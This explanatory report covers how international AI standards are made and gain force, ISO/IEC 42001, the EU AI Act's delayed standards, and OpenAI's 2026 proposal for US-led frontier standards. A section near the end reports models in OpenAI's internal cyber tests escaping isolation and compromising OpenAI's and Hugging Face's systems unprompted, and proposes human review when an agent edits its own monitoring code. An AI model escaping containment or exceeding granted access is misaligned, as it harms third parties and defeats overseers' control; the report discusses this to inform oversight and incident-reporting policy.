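# International AI standards: who should set them, according to frontier developers and governments

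## What is an AI standard, and how does one come to bind anyone?

An AI standard is a published, agreed specification of how people should build, measure, manage or report on AI systems. Manufacturers and governments have relied on standards for more than a century, including for screw threads, electrical plugs and food safety, and a growing number of committees have written them for AI since the late 2010s. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now argue that these models need standards that hold across borders. Many governments agree, but there is little consensus on who should write the standards, how binding they should be, or which country should lead. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "standard" for documents that vary widely in how binding they are.

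### What counts as a standard

The formal definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva organisations whose members are national bodies, one for each country. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. This definition does not oblige anyone to comply. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory" and calls a mandatory document of the same kind a "technical regulation". The treaty also covers documents that lack consensus, which the ISO and IEC definition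 leaves out.

*Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN, uses "normative documents" as the umbrella term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. In arguments about AI, people often use "standard" just as broadly, so it helps to define the related terms separately. A law binds everyone in a jurisdiction, and the state punishes those who break it. A licence is permission that an authority grants to a particular party and can take away, and the authority may require the party to meet a standard. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often made by a company to a government, in words that no standards body has approved. A company's safety policy is a set of rules that the company writes for itself and can rewrite.

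One company can follow several of these at once. When Anthropic (2025) announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, it also mentioned its Responsible Scaling Policy (its own framework for handling the risks of more capable models) and "additional voluntary commitments". The international standard is the only one of these texts that Anthropic could not have drafted to suit itself.

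### Four kinds of standard

Standards also differ in what they specify. Vocabulary and measurement standards define terms and measurement methods, so that two laboratories reporting the same number mean the same thing. ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, is an example of a vocabulary standard.

Management standards concern an organisation and its procedures, including who is responsible, how it assesses risk and what records it keeps. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, and it takes its basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989.

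Performance standards set a level that a system must reach. Under the 2017 digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a biometric matching system, such as one for face recognition, may mistake one person for another no more than once in 1,000 comparisons. A similar standard for frontier AI might bar developers from releasing a model that gives more than a set level of help with making weapons, if that help can be measured reliably.

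Incident-reporting standards specify what an organisation should record when something goes wrong, and in what format, so that others can compare cases. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. The framework serves this purpose, though it is not a formal standard in the ISO sense.

Treating different kinds of standards as the same thing causes confusion. A company that endorses "international AI standards" may mean shared terminology, while a legislator hears a limit on what the company can release. Supporting a common vocabulary commits a developer to almost nothing, but supporting a performance threshold could keep one of its products off the market.

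### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC publish the detailed procedure for making a formal international standard in their *Directives, Part 1*. The latest edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first to put both organisations under a single set of rules. Committees do most of the work. National bodies that sign up to take an active part in a committee are its participating members, and their votes carry extra weight.

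| Stage | What circulates | What moves it forward | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with at least four or five of them (depending on committee size) nominating experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus among the experts | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
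| Enquiry | Enquiry draft, to all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft, to all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 6 weeks |

According to ISO, every full member may vote on an enquiry draft, and the participating members of the committee that wrote it must vote. Abstentions and negative votes without reasons do not count in the ballots. ISO publishes the standard within six weeks of the end of the approval stage.

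Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and the ISO/IEC rules add that such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". For example, at Versailles in October 2024 the joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), resolved to launch a 12-week ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, even though Germany and the United Kingdom objected and Australia and Brazil abstained.

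Companies have no vote at any stage. Outside organisations can gain liaison status, which lets them comment and in some categories propose new work, but only if they are not-for-profit, so an industry association can qualify but OpenAI or Google could not. Developers usually take part through employees whom a national body nominates as experts. These experts write the working draft, which gives developers a good deal of influence over the text.

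Going through the four rounds of voting and comment once takes at least 38 weeks, excluding drafting, unless the first ballot is shortened. Committees can save time by skipping the committee draft, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. It is reasonable to expect a standard on a contested subject to take three years.

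### The case of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little longer, at just under 40 months. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists a start date of 26 August 2020, a draft on 9 November 2022 and publication on 18 December 2023. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the November 2022 draft, so the committee had settled the structure of its text before most of the public had used a chatbot of this kind.

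That matters less than one might think, because the standard contains very little about models. Under the published text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), an organisation must set up a management system for AI, meaning policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. It must:

- define the scope of the system;
- set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks;
- assess its risks in a way that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated;
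- choose controls, and check them against a reference list in an annex;
- assess the possible consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies.

It must also audit itself and have its top management review the results.

The organisation makes nearly all the substantive choices. It decides what the system covers and sets its own risk criteria. It can leave out controls on the reference list if it documents a reason, such as its own risk assessment finding them unnecessary. Designated managers then accept whatever risk remains. The standard sets no test that a model must pass and no limit on how dangerous it can be.

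A certificate to 42001 is therefore evidence that an outside auditor examined these arrangements, within the declared scope, and found that they met the requirements. This has some value, because a company without named responsibilities or a repeatable risk assessment would have trouble getting certified. But the certificate is weak evidence about any particular model. Two certified companies could accept quite different levels of risk, and a certified company could follow its own procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model.

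Anthropic described its certificate as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks, which is about right so long as it is read as a claim about the framework. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant, first certified in March 2025, was recertified with no non-conformities. The audit covered governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management, but an assistant can do well on all six and still give bad answers. Not every leading developer lists the certification among its published credentials. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists audits against security and privacy frameworks but not 42001, though OpenAI may still hold a certificate.

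Auditors are also subject to checks. Schellman Compliance issued Anthropic's certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, accredits Schellman to do such work. ISO/IEC have also written a standard, 42006, that sets requirements for anyone who audits against 42001. It was still a draft in October 2024, three months before Anthropic announced its certificate.

### From voluntary text to binding rule

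42001 obliges no one. Companies and governments still care a great deal about who writes standards like it, mostly because a voluntary standard can acquire force later through decisions its drafters do not control. The cover of the final draft of 42001 carried a standard warning to reviewers that national regulations might one day refer to it.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to refer to it in law. A legislature or regulator names a standard and requires people to follow it, or gives some legal advantage to those who do. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks for judging whether a company's risk management programme was reasonable. Lawmakers who do this must choose between citing a dated edition, which becomes outdated when the standard is revised, and citing whichever edition is latest, which lets the standards body change the content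 of the law without another vote in the legislature.

The European Union has a more elaborate version. Its laws on product safety, and now its AI Act, state essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to supply the detail. Once the Commission publishes the reference of the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it enjoys a legal presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The company remains free to comply some other way, but it must then make its own case to the authorities. Few firms want to do that, so a nominally voluntary text comes close to being the rule. (The European bodies are late with the standards for the AI Act.)

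A European standard creates a presumption of compliance only when the Commission publishes a reference to it. Slovenia's standards body published 42001 in May 2026 as a national version of a European standard (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026), but national adoption of this kind does not create the presumption.

Public procurement can impose a standard on suppliers without a general law. A government can refuse to buy from suppliers who do not meet a given specification, and those who want the business will meet it. OpenAI offers separate versions of ChatGPT and its programming interface for the US government under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, and also lists both under a Texas programme called TX-RAMP. Other buyers have no duty to ask for these things, but a large customer can still change what a supplier sells.

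Private contracts do much the same on a smaller scale. Business customers can use OpenAI's *Trust Portal* to begin a security review and access audit reports and certificates. If a customer's contract requires conformity with a standard, a breach of the standard is a breach of contract. Insurers can also make certification a condition of cover, or charge more without it. How far they will do so for frontier AI is uncertain, because they price risk from past losses and have few to work from.

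Courts can give a standard weight even when no law or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what careful people in the field do, but it seldom decides the case. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs with no working radios to receive the weather forecast lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may fall behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent even if it met every industry standard.

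### The World Trade Organization rule

Each of these routes depends on a particular legislature, buyer or court, whereas the trade rule works between countries. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement, a government that adopts a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it where they exist or are about to, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's legitimate objectives, which include national security and the protection of human health and safety. A regulation that pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with the relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other countries can rebut that presumption. Locks (2023) points out that parallel duties apply to national standards and to conformity assessment, the procedures for checking that a product complies.

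The effect is to give whoever writes the international standard some influence over later national rules. Azevedo (2025), in *From Transparency to Standards*, considers the agreement for this reason as a way to limit the fragmentation of AI regulation. But a text does not become an international standard just because several countries like it. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement has adopted six principles for making such standards:

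- transparency;
- openness;
- impartiality and consensus;
- effectiveness and relevance;
- coherence;
- attention to the needs of developing countries.

The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this test to the scheme behind a "dolphin-safe" tuna label. It declined to treat the scheme as an international standard because new countries could join the responsible organisation only by invitation. Even a good AI standard would probably fail the same test if it came from a closed group of allied countries or a group of leading companies.

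The rule does not oblige any country to regulate, and only a government can bring a complaint under it. It excludes government purchasing specifications, which fall under a separate agreement. It also covers only products, not services. An AI system inside a car or a medical device is clearly covered, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, so much of the frontier industry may lie outside the rule.

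### Who drafts, who decides, who checks, who enforces

"Who should set AI standards?" is therefore at least four questions, and for ISO/IEC 42001 each has a different answer. Experts nominated by national bodies and liaison organisations drafted the standard. National bodies voted on it, with one vote per country, whether or not the country had an AI industry. Private auditors check conformity, and accreditation bodies oversee the auditors. The company being audited normally pays the auditor.

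Drafting deserves more attention than it usually gets. By the approval stage, national bodies can accept or reject a text but can no longer change its technical content, so the early drafters have shaped most of what they vote on. A proposal that lets developers draft and governments decide may therefore give developers more influence than it appears to. Even a well-drafted standard can fail if the auditor lacks access to the model or the skill to test it.

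42001 has no enforcer of its own. If a certified company stopped following the standard, the auditor could withdraw its certificate, but the company could keep releasing models unless a law, a regulator or a customer required the certificate.

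## Which bodies write AI standards today?

At least eight bodies and schemes, including the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, produce AI standards or documents that serve some of the same purposes. Four are formal standards bodies with long-established voting rules. The others are a network of government institutes, an intergovernmental reporting scheme and two industry groups. The formal bodies have published far more than the others, but very little of it deals with frontier models.

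### The formal bodies

SC 42, the committee that wrote 42001, has the broadest remit. ISO and IEC created it in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) dates SC 42's first meeting to April 2018. The American national body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, has chaired the committee from the start. ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020. Later counts differ. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45, while ISO credits the committee with 59 that contribute to the United Nations development goals.

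These standards cover subjects such as data quality, risk management, the life cycle of AI systems and the robustness of neural networks. A frontier developer can use them, as Anthropic did with 42001, but they apply to AI systems in general. None of the projects that JTC 1 describes limits what a frontier model may do or provides a method for measuring whether it could help someone build a weapon. The robustness series comes closest to testing the model itself. One part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a network stays within set bounds, but these methods scale badly to models with billions of parameters.

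The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in Geneva, has more than 190 member states. Companies and universities that pay to join can submit drafts, but only states can take part in formal votes. Most of the ITU's AI standards, which it calls Recommendations, concern communications. A typical one, Y.3172 from 2019, describes an architecture for using machine learning in mobile networks. It is useful to phone operators but does not address how dangerous a model is.

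Companies have more formal power at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional association. Individuals vote in some IEEE ballots and organisations in others, so a company can sometimes vote under its own name, which it cannot do at ISO, IEC or the ITU. A draft passes if at least 75% of the balloting group respond and at least 75% of the votes are in favour. IEEE 7000, a process for handling ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, both date from 2021. Developers could apply them to a frontier model, but only in general terms.

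Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies from across Europe vote on its texts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts international standards from SC 42 and others, and writes its own to support EU law.

### Government institutes and the Hiroshima reports

National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In their mission statement, the members committed to bringing their research, testing and guidance closer together. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator.

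The international network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute, now CAISI, had done earlier the same year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable evaluation. These accounts are compatible, and a measurement body is probably easier to keep together when its members disagree about regulation.

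The network had ten members at the time of the change, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The network has no formal procedure for adopting a standard, and its members do not have to use a method that the others prefer. But its joint tests are more directly relevant to frontier models than most of what the formal bodies have published, because the institutes work on the models themselves.

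The Hiroshima scheme relies on disclosure instead. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework based on the code, separate from its framework for AI incidents. Organisations answer the same questions, including how they identify risks and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

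Frontier developers take part in the scheme, and outsiders can compare what they disclose. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and there is no pass mark. A company could meet all the framework's requirements by honestly describing weak safeguards.

### The industry groups

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Membership is for companies that build frontier models. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to write a safety framework and how to assess dangerous capabilities, and it gives members a way to share information about threats. Its reports address frontier AI safety more directly than anything from SC 42, but they describe what members do or think sensible, and no member has to follow them.

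The Forum is not on ISO's list of organisations in liaison with SC 42, although two related non-profits are: MLCommons, which produces benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI. Material from the Forum can still reach the committee informally, through members' employees who sit on national delegations.

A standard like 42001 requires a company to assess its risks, but an auditor still has to judge whether a particular assessment is good enough. The Appia Foundation aims to turn such general requirements into criteria that an assessor can apply. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, launched Appia on 17 June and promised testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of the components of AI systems.

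OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains why a developer might want shared criteria. When one company builds a model, another the computing infrastructure and a third the application, they could reuse each other's evidence. A hospital buying a medical assistant, for instance, might rely on an existing assessment of the underlying model rather than pay for a new one. OpenAI helped found Appia and the Frontier Model Forum, and takes part in SC 42.

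Both descriptions of Appia are about future work. Its usefulness for frontier models will depend on whether there are good standards to translate into criteria, since precise criteria cannot make up for a requirement nobody has agreed on. Appia could also gain more influence than its role suggests. If a standard calls for "appropriate" testing, whoever writes the assessment criteria largely decides how much testing that means.

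| Body or scheme | Who decides | Work on AI by late 2026 | Reach to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies | 45 to 59 standards, depending on the count | General rules that apply to any AI |
| ITU | Member states | Recommendations, mostly on communications | Very little |
| IEEE | Individuals or organisations, depending on the ballot | Standards on ethical design and transparency, among others | General rules only |
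| JTC 21 | European national bodies | First standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 | Only where a model is part of a high-risk system |
| Network of AI institutes | Government institutes, by agreement | Joint tests and shared methods | Direct, but no binding standard |
| Hiroshima framework | G7 governments agreed the code; the OECD runs the reporting | Published company reports | Direct, through self-reporting |
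| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Technical reports | Direct, but voluntary |
| Appia Foundation | Its participants, under the Linux Foundation | Launched in June 2026, with specifications to follow | Possible, if suitable standards exist |

### How Europe's standards fell behind its law

The AI Act is the best evidence of how formal bodies perform when a legislature depends on them. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In 2025, the Commission replaced it with an amended request that matched the final law.

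These standards were for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. The Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a company without harmonised standards has to work out for itself what that means. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) drew on interviews with 23 European organisations, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and called harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

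No standard was finished by the April 2025 deadline. That October, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked JTC 21 to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work, and they cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that this could undermine consensus. The objection has some force, because broad agreement is much of what distinguishes a formal standard from a text by a few specialists.

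CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by the end of July. It sets requirements for the management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. In that respect it resembles 42001, but 42001 lets a company choose its own risk criteria, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is presumably why Europe wanted its own standard.

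EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). It covers one of the ten subjects in the original request.

About 41 months passed between the request and that date, almost exactly as long as SC 42 needed for 42001, so JTC 21 was not unusually slow for formal standards work. The Commission's schedule was unrealistic from the start because it allowed less than two years for ten subjects, and the committee had to begin work before legislators had settled the text of the law.

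The EU eventually postponed the law's high-risk duties. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025. The part on AI, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postpones the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

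The regulation's preamble names the delayed standards as one of several reasons for the postponement. Member states were also late in setting up national authorities, and the Commission was late with its alternatives to standards, including "common specifications" that it can issue itself. JTC 21 is therefore not to blame for the whole delay. But partly because private committees missed a deadline, people affected by high-risk AI will wait at least another year for legal protections that a parliament had already voted for.

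The final text makes another postponement less likely. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so another late standard will not delay the duties unless legislators change the law again.

The request did not cover frontier models. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. Developers can use the code to show how they meet their duties, but according to the same preamble it has "limited legal effect" and creates no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard for these models would give developers more legal certainty but, judging by EN 18286, might take three years or more.

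### Who takes part

Formal bodies are in principle open to every country, but a smaller and richer group does most of the work. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers on SC 42, when ISO had more than 160 national members. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, lists 25 participating members for its May plenary in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Nigeria and South Africa are the only African countries on that list, and it includes no low-income countries.

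Even fewer countries hold leadership posts. In November 2024, SC 42's ten working groups had conveners from nine countries, and China was the only one that was not high-income. A South African helped lead one joint group on behalf of another ISO committee. Conveners run the meetings where experts write the drafts, so these posts matter more than countries' formally equal votes suggest.

Figures for civil society are harder to find. ISO's current list for SC 42 has 29 outside organisations in liaison, of which, by a rough count, three mainly represent consumers, workers or non-profit groups: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Liaisons need people with time to read long drafts and attend meetings for years, which a large company can pay for much more easily than a charity.

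National delegations also include company staff, so a list of countries doesn't show who employs the delegates. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that more than half of the 143 came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. The group has a clear position on corporate influence and classified the members itself, but outsiders have no official figures to check its count against.

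They lack those figures because CEN and CENELEC keep the records private. In a reply to the group, the European Commission (2025) said that members could see the committee's membership list and minutes on an internal platform, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider release. Anyone interested could apply to take part through a national body. When the group asked later that year which organisations the experts came from, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this, although seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and it decides which finished standards gain legal effect.

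Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

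The European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She also suggested ways the Commission could press CEN and CENELEC to be more open. The decision was about the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies dominate the drafting.

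The newer bodies are less open than the formal ones in some respects. The institutes' network has one member from Africa and none from Latin America, and the Frontier Model Forum has no seats for governments or civil society. Both can work faster as a result, but countries and groups outside them have less reason to accept what they produce.

### What is missing for frontier models

Some drafting of standards for frontier models is already under way in the Forum's reports, the institutes' shared methods and the EU's code of practice. The institutes also test some models. OpenAI reports that testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. But the institutes generally depend on developers for access before release. Without an agreed standard, they can report what they find but cannot certify that a model complies.

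The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. But the office has no authority over a model that a company keeps off the European market.

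No international body has yet adopted a standard that sets how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable, or what evidence a developer must produce before release. SC 42 has a recognised procedure for making such a decision, but it has not taken up the subject and would probably need years to finish. The institutes know the subject much better but have no mandate to decide it. For now, each developer sets its own threshold, subject to any law that applies where it sells.

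## What has OpenAI asked the United States to lead?

OpenAI wants the United States to lead other countries in writing the standards that frontier models still lack. It made this proposal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. The proposal covers frontier models in general and recursive self-improvement (RSI) in particular, by which OpenAI means AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI is also trying to build such systems, and the first goal it lists in the proposal is to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people involved in the process.

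### Who would write the standards

The work would build on national AI institutes in ten countries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists them as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All except Germany and India were members in their own right of the institutes' international network when it changed its name in December 2025. OpenAI's list does not include the EU, which was a member, or China.

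Standard setting would run through CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, and through national industry bodies. Six days earlier, OpenAI had said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such an industry body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Industry bodies would probably give companies a more direct role than ISO and IEC, where companies cannot vote.

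OpenAI wants the drafters to consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. It also wants standards that do not favour particular companies, countries or business models. Other governments may doubt that an office of the US Commerce Department can be neutral between countries. If they could join the process only by invitation, the resulting standards would probably not count as international under WTO rules.

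The standards would apply to frontier models, which the drafters would identify with capability benchmarks. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, takes the same approach to American law, proposing rules that cover the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and leave start-ups alone. Capability is a sensible basis because it is closely related to risk, but the threshold is hard to set. If it rises with the best models, a model as capable as today's frontier will eventually fall outside the rules, even though it is no less dangerous. A fixed threshold would eventually cover far more than a handful of developers if, as Lehane expects, models from around the world, including open ones, approach today's frontier.

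### What the standards would cover

*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the standards would provide "a common technical foundation" for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

The standards would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), including how much autonomous research happens inside an AI company. At present, companies measure this themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Another company could use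 the same terms for quite different systems, and outsiders would have no good way to compare them.

The 2028 date may also help explain why OpenAI turned to CAISI and the institutes instead of a formal standards body. If a standard begun in September 2026 took as long as ISO/IEC 42001, it would appear in January 2030, almost two years after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

A standard for **human oversight of automated research** would specify which automated processes should trigger immediate human review. One trigger might be an agent editing the code that monitors it. OpenAI worries that careless recursive self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. Triggers would bring a person in at the right moment, but that person would still need to be able to follow what the system was doing.

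**Incident reporting.** Companies and governments would classify, track and report incidents in the same way, using common severity levels. *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) cites an OpenAI official as saying that the aim was to cover incidents both in testing before deployment and in the real world. The previous weekend, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such an arrangement works only if both sides agree on which incidents are that serious.

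Agreement may be slow even within one country. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident at the company as a preview of what could go wrong. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on its models, with safeguards reduced to show the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

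OpenAI says the incident was not a direct result of RSI, so it supports the parts of the proposal on oversight and incident reporting more than the part on measuring RSI. It especially supports covering incidents before deployment, because the harm occurred during testing. A reporting scheme limited to released products would have missed it, and a government review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

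The incident also shows a weakness of voluntary standards, because the victim was an outside company with no say over OpenAI's precautions. Lehane partly accepts this. He wants the law to require prompt written notice to affected parties when a model under development gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information.

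### What the standards would not do

OpenAI says that the standards "would not be licenses", mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements. National governments would decide whether and how to put them into law. Formal standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 work the same way, so this is a smaller concession than it may seem.

OpenAI compares its plan with aviation and financial stability, where, by its account, countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. OpenAI intends the comparison to reassure governments about sovereignty, but it gives them no reason to avoid licensing, since national regulators license both airlines and banks. Following the model of these two fields would probably mean combining common technical standards with binding national approval, which goes further than anything in OpenAI's description of the standards themselves.

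### Why the United States?

OpenAI had already made much of its case for American leadership in June 2026, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. It argued that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, ability to coordinate with international partners, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added that many of the building blocks of a safety framework already exist in the United States, including developers' voluntary commitments to the White House and their partnerships with CAISI.

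These are good reasons for the United States to do much of the testing, since finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes people who know how such weapons work and a secure place to run the tests. The same reasons give less support to letting the United States decide how much risk other countries should accept. Basing international standards on classified evidence also has a drawback, because most other governments cannot check it.

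Lehane also appeals to national interest, arguing that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone" because people and governments will not adopt technology they do not trust. This argument might persuade Congress, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that does not want the United States to win.

American leadership is also in some tension with another of OpenAI's commitments. *Built for broad benefit*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, says the company does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Letting each country decide what to adopt avoids part of the problem, but whoever leads the drafting still has considerable influence over the options.

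### How the position moved

In 2025, OpenAI's advice to the White House was largely about competition with China. In its March submission for the administration's AI action plan, OpenAI promised higher productivity over the next decade and asked for a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added only 51. OpenAI called electricity "a strategic asset" that underpins the American lead in AI.

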